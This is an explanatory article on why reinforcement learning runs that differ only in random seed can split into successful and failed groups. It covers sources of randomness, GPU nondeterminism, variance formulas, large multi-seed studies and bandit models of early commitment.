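# Bimodal training outcomes across random seeds in reinforcement learning

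## What a random seed changes in a training run

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes itself so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. This process depends on chance at many points. The computer uses random number generators at those points, and the seed is the number that starts the generators.

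Two training runs with the same configuration (code, data, environment, model and settings) but different seeds can produce different results. The difference is usually modest, but for some configurations the runs fall into two groups, one that learns the task and one that never does. A distribution of outcomes with two separate peaks is bimodal, and its average may not match any observed run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) was an early paper to argue that seeds deserve this much concern, since even averages over several seeds can mislead.

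### The learning loop

The learning program is the agent, and the world it acts in, often a simulator or a game, is the environment. Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, give the usual formal version. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, a single game for instance. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

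G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and four methods come up repeatedly in work on seeds. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It stores past experience in a large buffer and learns from small random samples, or minibatches. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a policy gradient method, which means it raises the probability of actions in proportion to how well they turned out. It limits how far one update can move the policy and discards its data after a few passes. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) reuses old experience, as DQN does, and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a policy gradient method for language models. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and training raises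 the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group scores the same, that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent has learned so far. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, put this at the root of the field's trouble with reproducibility. An image classifier, by contrast, gets the same photographs whatever its current weights are. An agent that stumbles on a reward in its first hundred episodes can learn from it, which makes the agent more likely to reach the reward again and collect more examples of success. An otherwise identical agent that took a different early action may keep collecting episodes without any reward. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations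 for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect.

Small differences also grow in ordinary supervised training, where the data stay fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both onward with the same batches and noise. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into different basins, regions of parameter space from which training leads to the same kind of solution. The same change made later did not have this effect. Even the copies that diverged reached similar performance, so divergence in the weights is not enough to make some runs succeed and others fail.

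Feedback through the data is the obvious candidate for what turns small differences between seeds into large differences in outcome. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) offers some indirect support. In its supervised experiments, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the score range, while for PPO on simulated control tasks they spanned about 29% on average. The comparison is loose, because accuracy on photographs and the return of a walking robot are different quantities, but the gap is large. Feedback doesn't always amplify seed differences, however. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), changing the seed changed the data order and the sampled answers, yet the three seeds at each learning rate either all collapsed in the same batch or all trained stably.

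### What the seed sets

Nagarajan and colleagues sorted the randomness in a typical program by source. The network's initial weights are random, as are the choice of minibatches from the buffer and many of the agent's actions. Their DQN agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to a tenth over the first million frames of play. The environment may also be random. In the version of the Atari games with "sticky actions", the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose. In the version without sticky actions, the agent idles for a random number of steps at the start of each episode so that games do not all begin alike. The arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU) is another source of randomness, which no seed controls.

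Most programs seed all of this at once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical routine, which passes one integer to the generators of Python, the numerical library NumPy and the neural network library PyTorch. This is convenient, but it ties the sources of randomness together, because one extra draw from a shared generator shifts every later draw. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a seed that produced a failure to produce another after the code is edited. Calling a seed "bad" is reasonable as long as the program and machine stay the same. For anyone else's experiment, the failure rate is informative, but a list of the seeds that failed is of little use.

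Nagarajan and colleagues separated the sources of randomness by giving exploration, minibatches, idle steps and sticky actions their own random number generators and switching the GPU to deterministic routines. Five runs were then identical, including their weights. Next, they let one source vary at a time and trained five DQN agents per condition on Breakout for 20 million steps. The final scores were as follows:

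| What differed between the five runs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Environment (sticky actions) | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

Each source of randomness was enough on its own to spread the scores, but the table does not reliably rank the sources by the size of their effect. Five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the paper reports only one significant difference in variance, between initial weights and GPU arithmetic, at the lenient 10% level. The sticky-action agents also had a low mean because they played a harder game. In every condition the spread was small at first and grew during training, as expected from the cascading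 effect.

With language models the list changes, because training starts from an existing model. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model with GRPO to locate items on a computer screen. Its three runs started from byte-identical weights, and the seed determined which 8,000 prompts to use, their order, and the random draws behind each sampled answer. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a question-answering system, and the seed that varied between runs determined only the grouping and order of the training questions. So "three seeds" can mean quite different amounts of randomness in different papers.

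### Same seed, different run

Training runs often differ even with the same seed because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and some of its routines add the pieces in the order the cores finish, which can vary between runs.

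Such differences produced the GPU row of the Breakout table. Those five agents had the same initial weights, exploratory actions and deterministic game, and for tens of thousands of steps they also had the same experiences. Then the accumulated rounding differences became large enough to change a choice between two actions. The games diverged, the buffers filled with different experiences, and the final scores were spread by 12% of their mean. A program that is deterministic on one machine can also produce different results on another. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different GPUs and software versions, each machine reproduced its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed.

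*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation in language models' outputs mainly to changes in batch size, rather than to cores finishing in random order. The routines that compute an answer give the same bits every time for the same input, but they add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words); then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

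*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is more exposed to small numerical differences than plain text generation because it usually runs two engines, one to generate answers and one to compute the updates. If the engines disagree slightly about the probability of a token, the update no longer optimizes the intended objective. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, reward collapsed partway through a run that left the disagreement uncorrected, while a run with a statistical correction and a run with exactly matching engines both trained smoothly. This mismatch is separate from run-to-run randomness, because it can damage a run even if every rerun reproduces it perfectly. Work on removing it was still under way in August 2026, when vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) proposed a unified execution path for both engines.

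The effect of the randomness that remains when the seed is fixed varies widely. LODESTAR repeated one training run with the same seed and data file, and the score moved by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across data seeds. Although this was only one rerun, it suggests that the remaining noise is well below the effect of the seed. In contrast, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) found a large effect when it tested Circuit Training, Google's program for arranging large blocks on a chip. With the same machine, software environment, chip design and seed, one run converged and another diverged. A conventional optimizer gave the same result every time under the same conditions, so the variation came from the learning program, not the computer.

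A training run can be repeated exactly, but this can take more than fixing the seed. The robot simulator Gazebo normally exchanges messages with the learning program at variable delays, so the simulated robot's path drifts from trial to trial. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) rebuilt this link so that the two programs advance in lockstep. Five PPO runs with the same seed then produced identical weights at every checkpoint, while five runs with different seeds scored 18.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) made GRPO training repeatable for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Besides fixing the seed, this required changes to the arithmetic routines, the random sampler, the attention code, the communication between GPUs and several library settings. Two runs then gave identical curves,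 but text generation took about 34% longer on average.

Many researchers do not make their training runs fully deterministic. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of language-model agents, fixes its seed at 0 but states that its distributed computation may not repeat bit for bit. In such work, the seed limits the possible outcomes but does not determine which one occurs, so a second run at seed 0 is in effect another draw from the distribution of outcomes.

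### Two groups of runs

The simplest model of that distribution has two parts. Let M be a run's score. A run succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. Successful runs have scores with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and failed runs have scores with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The probability p applies to whole training runs, not individual games. An algorithm whose every agent wins 70% of its games has the same overall win rate as one that produces a perfect agent in 70% of runs and a useless one in the rest, but their scores are distributed very differently across runs.

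The variance follows from two averages:

E[M] = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

E[M²] = p(σ₁² + μ₁²) + (1 − p)(σ₀² + μ₀²)

Subtracting the square of the first from the second leaves the two variances with their weights, plus pμ₁² + (1 − p)μ₀² − (pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀)². Multiplied out, that last expression is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)². Hence

Var(M) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)² + pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₀²

In a hypothetical example scored from 0 to 1,000, 70% of runs score near 900 and 30% score near 0. (Tanaka and Mahmood found a failed group of that size for PPO on a pendulum task.) The mean is 630, which no run comes near. The gap between the groups contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × 900² = 170,100 to the variance. If the standard deviation is 50 among the successes and 20 among the failures, the spread within each group adds 1,750 and 120, respectively. The total variance is 171,970, with 99% coming from the gap between the groups, and the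 standard deviation is about 415. The interval within one standard deviation of the mean runs from 215 to 1,045, so it excludes every failed run and extends past the highest possible score.

The dominant term in the formula is the same for p and 1 − p, so an algorithm that fails 30% of the time has nearly the same standard deviation as one that fails 70% of the time. A large standard deviation also doesn't prove that there are two groups, except in extreme cases. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, a distribution with one peak cannot have a standard deviation above about 333, so a value of 415 rules out a single peak. Most real values are below that limit and could come from a distribution with one peak or two.

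Other distributions can be mistaken for bimodal ones. A wide single peak has most of its runs near the middle, where a bimodal distribution has few or none. A skewed distribution has one peak and a long tail. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, roughly 5% of DQN runs on a small navigation task did very badly; a sample of ten runs will miss such a tail about 60% of the time. Scores can also fill the whole range with no gap, in which case any failure rate depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The mixture model can also produce a single peak. Two equally large bell curves of equal width combine into one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so a histogram with one peak may still reflect two mechanisms.

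Mohan and colleagues checked formally for multiple peaks with the folding test. It folds the distribution at a pivot, so that one side lies on top of the other, and measures how much variance remains. Folding the 70/30 example at 450 lines up the two peaks and leaves only the variance within the groups, about 1% of the total. A bell curve folded at its center keeps 36% of its variance, and an even spread keeps 25%. The test uses 25% as its threshold, and a lower value suggests several peaks. Because an even spread falls on the threshold, the test is not very informative about that case when there are few runs.

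*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which used a language model to evolve new learning algorithms, gives a small example. One of its tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Eight of ten seeds scored between −120.6 and −153.9, and the other two scored exactly −200. The mean is −144.9, and by the formula, the gap between the two groups accounts for about 89% of the variance. At a success rate of 80%, an experiment with only three seeds would miss the failing group about half the time. The baseline algorithm scored −200 on all ten seeds, so it had no variance even though it performed worse.

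### Whether a run has failed

Mountain Car subtracts a point per step, and common versions stop the episode after 200 steps, so the two scores of exactly −200 mean only that the car had not reached the top in time. A car that needed 210 steps would get the same score as one that would never have arrived. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shortest limit made the runs look better and much more alike. A cutoff can therefore hide how bad the bad runs are. It can also make a long tail look like a second peak by giving the runs in it the same score.

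The choice between final performance and the average over the whole run matters at least as much. Tanaka and Mahmood define a run's performance as the average return over all its episodes, so runs that learn early score higher. Patterson and colleagues also usually use such an average, though their best-known two-peaked result, for DQN on Mountain Car, concerns final performance. Both measures are valid, but they can give different results. When Tanaka and Mahmood scored only the last 100,000 steps, the range covering the middle 90% of runs widened from 29% to 33% of the scale for PPO and from 20% to 25% for SAC. It narrowed slightly for TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment.

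The same set of runs can look bimodal or not depending on when and how performance is measured. Suppose, hypothetically, that every run scores 0 until the agent discovers a trick, then scores 900 from that point on, and that the discoveries are spread evenly over 10 million steps. At 10 million steps, every run scores 900, so the distribution has a single peak. At 5 million steps, half the runs score 900 and half score 0, so the distribution is bimodal, with a failure rate of 50%. If each run's score is instead averaged over the full 10 million steps, a run that made the discovery at 1 million steps scores 810 and one that made it at 8 million scores 180. These averages are spread evenly between 0 and 900, with no peaks.

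A run measured only at its last checkpoint may also look failed because its score was temporarily low. Nagarajan and colleagues saw their agent's score from a given starting position swing sharply between consecutive evaluations. Mohan and colleagues guard against this by averaging evaluations at 95%, 97.5% and 100% of training.

It is harder to tell whether failed runs only needed a larger training budget. Patterson and colleagues advise looking at the learning curve, because a run whose curve has been flat for a long time has probably reached its final level. That advice is less safe for a run that stays at zero. In their first example, an agent in a maze had a return of practically zero for a long stretch and then became nearly optimal. Training for longer is a better check. If success depends on a lucky discovery that is equally likely at every step, a failure rate of 30% should drop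 to 9% when the budget doubles and to about 3% when it triples. If it stays near 30%, the failed runs are stuck.

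## How often outcomes split: studies that trained many identical agents

A failure rate of 30% is easy to miss in a small experiment. About one set of five runs in six will contain no failures, and if a set contains one or two, it is hard to tell whether they were bad luck or part of a second group of outcomes. Early studies of seeds used few more runs than this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by Henderson and colleagues, reports ten runs of one configuration on a simulated running robot. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed enough to pass for those of different algorithms. The experiment showed that averages over a few runs can mislead, but ten runs are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution.

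In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) also used ten seeds, for each of three algorithms on five Atari games, but they had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q*bert, the scores of a single agent trained with A2C had two peaks, and the average over all ten agents, about 2,425 points, was among the rarest scores. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when they pooled the games of all ten agents. Only the Space Invaders pattern suggests that runs differed, because the ten Q*bert agents could all have had the same distribution of scores. Testing whether runs split requires one score per run and many runs.

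### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood provide the largest set of such scores, from 11,800 runs. They trained 100 agents with PPO and 100 with SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Eleven tasks came from a standard set built on the MuJoCo physics simulator and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose bodies range from a single pendulum to a dog with 38 controls. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. Each algorithm used the same settings on every task.

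The distributions came in three shapes: roughly normal, single-peaked but skewed, and bimodal. Tanaka and Mahmood sorted them by eye, from histograms with ten bars and a smoothed curve, and did not report how many had each shape. They also used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a normal distribution. At the usual 5% level, the test rejected normality for roughly 80 of the 118 pairs of task and algorithm and found no significant evidence against it for the other 32% or so.

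Those 80 may include skewed distributions, long tails, and scores piled just above zero on a task that no agent learned, because the test rejects these as well as split outcomes. It would certainly reject 100 runs that divided cleanly into 70 successes and 30 failures. So the share of clean splits is at most 68%, and probably much lower.

The clearest split was among PPO runs on pendulum-swingup. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The agent earns reward only when the pendulum is close to upright. About 30% of the runs formed a peak around zero, and the rest learned the task to some degree.

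### What an average over the whole run hides

Tanaka and Mahmood score each run by its average return over all 10 million steps, so a run they call "failed" could still have ended with a good policy. This matters little for the pendulum, because returns in the control suite cannot fall below zero and every pendulum episode has the same length. An agent that scored 900 in only the last tenth of training would average at least 90 over the whole run. Runs that averaged close to zero can therefore have succeeded for at most a small part of training, though some may have been about to learn when it ended.

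Scores in the middle of the range are much harder to interpret, because they can come from agents that learned late, agents that learned immediately and collapsed halfway, or agents that were mediocre throughout.

The weakest PPO runs were evidently not catching up as training ended. Averaged over the 48 control suite tasks, the 5th percentile of PPO's runs was 20.6% of the maximum score for the whole run and 21.1% for the last 100,000 steps, while the 95th percentile rose from 35.1% to 39.2%. For DQN, which Tanaka and Mahmood tested on five Atari games, the 95th percentile rose from 28.4% to 31.8%, but the 5th percentile fell from 11.1% to 8.2%. Some DQN runs probably got worse late in training, which a whole-run average would largely conceal.

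### How far the runs spread

Besides PPO, SAC and DQN, Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents per task with TD-MPC, its successor TD-MPC2, and Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. They again measured spread by the range of the middle 90% of runs, as a percentage of the score scale.

They excluded 27 of the 48 control tasks before averaging that range, because on each of them at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. PPO fell below that threshold on 26 tasks, SAC on 24, TD-MPC2 on 19 and TD-MPC on 17. The exclusion is reasonable, since 100 agents that all fail have nearly identical scores and would make an algorithm look reliable. The spreads below cover the remaining 21 control tasks for these four algorithms, while their median scores cover all 48. The DQN and Rainbow rows cover the five Atari games.

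| Algorithm | Steps per run | Median score | Middle 90% of runs, whole run | Middle 90% of runs, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.9% | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC | 0.5 million | 39.8% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.5 million | 40.7% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| DQN | 50 million | 23.2% | 17.4% | 23.6% |
| Rainbow | 50 million | 56.7% | 14.3% | 20.8% |

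The ranking of the first four does not depend much on which tasks remain. When Tanaka and Mahmood dropped only the tasks that each algorithm itself had failed, PPO still had the widest spread at 28.2% and TD-MPC the narrowest at 13.4%. A better algorithm is not necessarily more consistent. Averaged over the Atari games, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 48.8% and DQN's 95th percentile was 28.4%, so a poor Rainbow run typically beat an excellent DQN run. But the spread among Rainbow's runs was nearly as wide as among DQN's.

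These averages don't directly show how many peaks the outcomes have. On walker-stand, where a two-legged body has to stand upright, PPO's runs ranged from about 200 to 900, but a clean split would also produce a range like that. The averages do limit how many tasks can split cleanly. If a task has a failed group and a successful group, each with more than 5% of the runs and at least half the scale apart, the middle 90% of runs must cover at least about 50% of the scale. PPO's average range of 29.3% across 21 tasks adds up to 615 percentage points, enough for 12 such tasks if the other nine had no spread. The same arithmetic gives at most eight tasks for SAC, seven for TD-MPC2 and five for TD-MPC. The true numbers must be lower, because tasks like walker-stand use up part of the total and hardly any task has zero spread.

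Supervised training produced much more uniform results. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 networks to recognize handwritten digits, 100 to classify small photographs and 100 to detect objects in larger ones, and none collapsed. Part of the contrast with reinforcement learning may come from task difficulty, since the three supervised tasks are old benchmarks that standard networks handle easily, while PPO failed on more than half of the control suite. Supervised tasks that a network can barely learn might show more failures.

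### Small tasks with 250 or 1,000 agents

When agents take minutes to train, researchers can do more runs and also vary the settings. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues ran four algorithms on six small environments, with 250 runs for every combination of algorithm, environment and settings. Two of the algorithms, one of them DQN, used neural networks.

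Patterson and colleagues' first example is DQN with a popular library's default settings on Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. About 70% of runs clustered around a return of 20, no better than random actions, and about 30% clustered around 250. They describe the lower group as catastrophic failures. These figures imply a mean near 89, but again hardly any run had a return close to the mean.

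That description may be too strong, because of how the score works. Here too, a run's score is its average return over all episodes, within 100,000 steps of training. Cartpole normally pays one point for each step that the pole stays up, so every run collects about 100,000 points, and its average return is simply 100,000 divided by the number of episodes. Bad episodes are short, so a struggling agent gets through a great many of them. Imagine an agent that drops the pole after 20 steps in every episode for the first 80,000 steps, then balances it perfectly up to the 500-step limit. It completes 4,000 bad episodes and 40 perfect ones, for an average return of about 25. That agent has mastered the task, but its score puts it among the failures. The lower peak therefore shows that most runs did not learn early. How many never learned at all is a separate question, which this score cannot answer.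 (The pendulum result does not have this problem, since good and bad episodes there are equally long.)

The shape of the distribution also changed with the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Among the four step sizes that Patterson and colleagues plotted for Cartpole, one gave the best top runs, another the best average and a third the fewest very poor runs. On Puddle World, where the agent crosses a small map and loses points for stepping in puddles, DQN's distribution had two peaks at every step size, near −600 and near −200. With smaller steps, more runs reached the better peak, which raised the success rate p in the two-group model, but the mean of the successful runs did not change. A failure rate measured at one step size is therefore a poor guide to the same algorithm's failure rate at another.

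In their guide to experimental design, Patterson and colleagues describe DQN's results on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently between two flags. For one step size, the distribution had a main peak and a long tail of bad runs. In an experiment with three seeds, all three would most likely come from the main peak, and the algorithm would look stable. In some of the bad runs, the lander flew away and lost points until the episode was cut off. On Cliff World, a grid with a cliff along one edge, some agents sat in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Patterson and colleagues saw rare disasters like these from DQN in nearly every environment they tried.

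Whether a few disastrous runs count as a second group or as a tail is partly subjective. The guide's example of a long tail came from the navigation task Puddle World, yet the benchmark paper calls DQN's distribution on that task bimodal at every step size. Different settings or scores may explain the difference. But the guide's tail held only about 5% of the 250 runs, or 12 to 13 runs, and a group that small may look like a low hump or a tail depending on how tightly its scores cluster.

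The example with the most runs also comes from the guide. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car and scored each by its final performance after 100,000 steps, so agents that learned late within that budget still got credit for it. Most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250, with a mean of about −425. If both peaks are narrow, that mean implies that roughly one agent in eight was in the better group. The distribution is clearly bimodal, but both groups performed poorly, so the split is not between success and failure. Most runs of RLDISCOVER's evolved algorithm did far better than even the better group on the same task, though under a different episode limit.

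### Goal-conditioned agents

Two recent studies of goal-conditioned learning give less support to the idea that outcomes split into two groups. In this setting, the agent receives a goal along with the current state, and one network has to learn to reach many different goals.

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained 20 agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid. An agent had 16 moves to reach its goal and earned a reward only on arrival. After 500 training episodes, Dash tested each agent from every starting square to every goal, with random exploration switched off. All-or-nothing results should be especially likely in a setting like this, because an agent learns nothing from an episode until it happens to reach the goal.

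Dash lists all 20 success rates, which range from 0.26 to 0.67 with a mean of 0.44. The widest gap, between 0.30 and 0.39, separates six weak runs from the rest, but the other 14 climb to 0.67 in small steps. The folding test also narrowly favors a single peak, since folding the scores at the test's pivot leaves about 29% of their variance, just above the 25% threshold. Twenty runs cannot rule out two overlapping groups, but there is no sign of clearly separate successful and failed groups.

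The outcomes for single goals are much closer to all-or-nothing. Dash sorted 7,760 combinations of trained agent and goal, from this experiment and four variants, by where the agent ended up from each starting square. In 54% of them, most squares led to one wrong destination or loop, and average success was 7%. In 17%, at least three quarters of the squares led to the goal, and average success was 94%. Only 4% fell into the "partial" class, with success around 55%. In the remaining quarter, the squares led to several different places, and average success was 24%. The contrast in success between classes is partly a result of how they are defined, since they depend on how many squares lead to the goal, which is nearly the same as success.

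An average over 64 goals can hide sharp successes and failures on individual goals. But if the goals succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 0.06, and the observed value is 0.13. Goals within a run must therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so some runs are better than others, although the differences are a matter of degree. The agents may also have still been learning after 500 episodes, and longer training could narrow or widen the differences between runs.

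The second study, *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026), found little variation between seeds. It examined offline learning, where the agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded movements. The study tested four algorithms on two maze tasks and two object-handling tasks, with 64 combinations of settings and five seeds for each. The variance of the success rate between seeds, averaged over the settings, was between 0.0012 and 0.0056, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.035 to 0.075.

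Variances this small leave little room for split outcomes. If one run in five dropped from 80% success to zero, the variance for that combination of settings would be 0.16 by the study's formula. Even the highest average, 0.0056, allows at most two such cases among 64 combinations. This seems to be good evidence for the feedback explanation, because the split disappears when offline training removes the feedback.

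The design of the experiment weakens that conclusion considerably. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every run in each later phase from a single checkpoint, taken from a seed with typical results under the previous phase's best settings. They measured the variance in the final phase, so the five seeds began with the same partly trained network and differed only in the order of the data and the choice of practice goals. The restarts had already discarded any run that went wrong early. The result shows that late training on fixed data is stable across seeds, but complete offline runs from different initial weights could still split.

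### How common two groups are

True bimodality seems to occur in a minority of cases, but it isn't rare. It has occurred with PPO on a pendulum and with DQN on Cartpole, Puddle World and Mountain Car, and Tanaka and Mahmood found it often enough to treat it as one of three standard distribution shapes. Nobody has published a count that would give a proportion. The spread of results gives only loose upper limits of 12 of 21 tasks for PPO and five for TD-MPC. Skewed distributions and wide single peaks are probably more common than bimodal ones, and for many pairs of task and algorithm all the runs fail.

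A histogram of 100 runs can establish a large split. If 30 of the 100 runs sit near zero and hardly any lie between them and the others, the second group is real, and the underlying failure rate is between about 22% and 40%. Distinguishing an algorithm that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 35% of the time would take many more runs. Small groups are also hard to detect. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs will not appear in 37% of samples of 100, and a sample with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

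Shallow dips in a histogram may be due to chance. With 100 runs and ten bars, each bar holds ten runs on average, and chance alone easily shifts that count by three or more. Among 118 histograms, some will have two humps that would not appear in a second batch of 100 seeds. A formal test that corrects for the number of tasks would help, as would repeating the doubtful cases with new seeds.

The choice of tasks may distort these results more than the number of runs does. Two groups can appear only where an algorithm can learn a task but doesn't do so reliably. If the task is too easy, all the runs succeed, and if it is too hard, they all fail. With PPO's settings, at least 26 of the 48 control suite tasks were on the hard side, so they had little chance of showing a split. Better settings or longer training could move some of those tasks into the middle range and push others out of it. The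 48 tasks also aren't independent samples, since 16 of them involve three kinds of body (a dog, a humanoid and a robot arm), and tasks with the same body may well fail together.

Researchers' choice of tasks also skews how often split outcomes appear in studies. Patterson and colleagues chose environments that would reveal differences between algorithms and avoided those where exploration is especially hard. If some agents fail because they never find the reward, as seems likely for the pendulum, that choice excluded the tasks most likely to split the runs. Examples in papers tend to overrepresent splits, because a histogram with two tall peaks makes a better illustration than a slightly skewed one. A fair estimate would need a list of tasks fixed in advance, a stated rule for failure, and a count that includes tasks where outcomes didn't split.

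## Mathematical models of why identical runs diverge

A histogram with two peaks shows that runs split into two groups, but not why. Simple models suggest three possible causes. A policy may settle on a mediocre action after a few chance samples, then collect data that keep it choosing that action. Training may end before the policy finds the reward. Or runs may start near a boundary between two solutions and end up on different sides. Each cause implies different effects from longer training, shared initial weights, extra exploration and restarts, so experiments can tell them apart, at least in principle.

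### Early commitment in a two-armed bandit

A bandit is the simplest reinforcement learning problem. The agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions, or arms, and each pick pays a reward straight away. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0.7. The policy stores one number per arm, θ₁ for the better arm and θ₂ for the worse one, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The better arm's probability is

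p = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

After each pull, plain policy gradient changes both numbers. With reward r and learning rate η, the rule is

pulled arm: θ ← θ + η × (1 − its probability) × r

other arm: θ ← θ − η × (its probability) × r

Both rewards are positive, so whichever arm the agent pulls becomes more likely. Only the difference z = θ₁ − θ₂ matters. A pull of the better arm adds 2η(1 − p) to z, and a pull of the worse arm subtracts 1.4ηp. The average change is 0.6ηp(1 − p), which is always positive, so runs drift toward the better arm on average. But the first few pulls can easily send a single run toward the worse one.

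The table gives the probability of choosing the better arm after each pull in two runs with η = 1 that both start at p = 50%. One run pulls the better arm three times, as about 30% of runs will. The other pulls the worse arm three times, as about 25% will. The last column repeats this unlucky run under a different update rule, the natural policy gradient.

| Pulls so far | Plain gradient, better arm each time | Plain gradient, worse arm each time | Natural gradient, worse arm each time |
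|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 82% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 87% | 18% | 5% |

Under the plain gradient, the unlucky run can still recover. Each further pull of the worse arm has less effect than the one before, because the step is proportional to p, but a single pull of the better arm would raise p from 18% back to 53%.

The natural policy gradient rescales each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. For a softmax bandit, each pull moves z toward the pulled arm by ηr divided by that arm's probability. With exact gradients, this method learns much faster than the plain version. With sampled actions, however, steps toward the worse arm no longer shrink toward zero as the better arm becomes unlikely. Every pull of the worse arm lowers z by at least 0.7, which roughly halves the odds of the better arm. After three such pulls, the chance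 that the agent never tries the better arm again is about 91%. Overall, about one run in three never tries it at all. If an unlucky run does try it at p = 5%, that one pull adds about 22 to z and makes the better arm all but certain, so runs end up choosing either the better arm or the worse one almost every time.

A run can pull the worse arm forever only if the better arm's probability shrinks fast enough. If p₁, p₂, p₃, … are the better arm's probabilities during an unbroken series of bad pulls, the chance that the series never ends is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Under the natural gradient, each term is at most half the one before, so the sum is finite. Under the plain gradient, the terms shrink only like 1/t, where t is the number of pulls, so the sum is infinite and the agent eventually tries the better arm.

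### The commitment theorems

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved a version of this for two arms that pay exactly 1 and 0. The agent uses the natural policy gradient with a fixed step size η and a fixed negative baseline b. (A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward before the update.) Under these conditions, the probability of pulling the worse arm forever is above zero from any starting point. For a starting difference z₀ of zero or less, it is at least

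(1 − e^z₀) × (1 − e^(z₀ + ηb))^(−1/(ηb))

With z₀ = −1 (which gives the better arm a 27% chance at the start), η = 0.5 and b = −1, this comes to 38%. In a simulation with b = −1, Chung and colleagues trained 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

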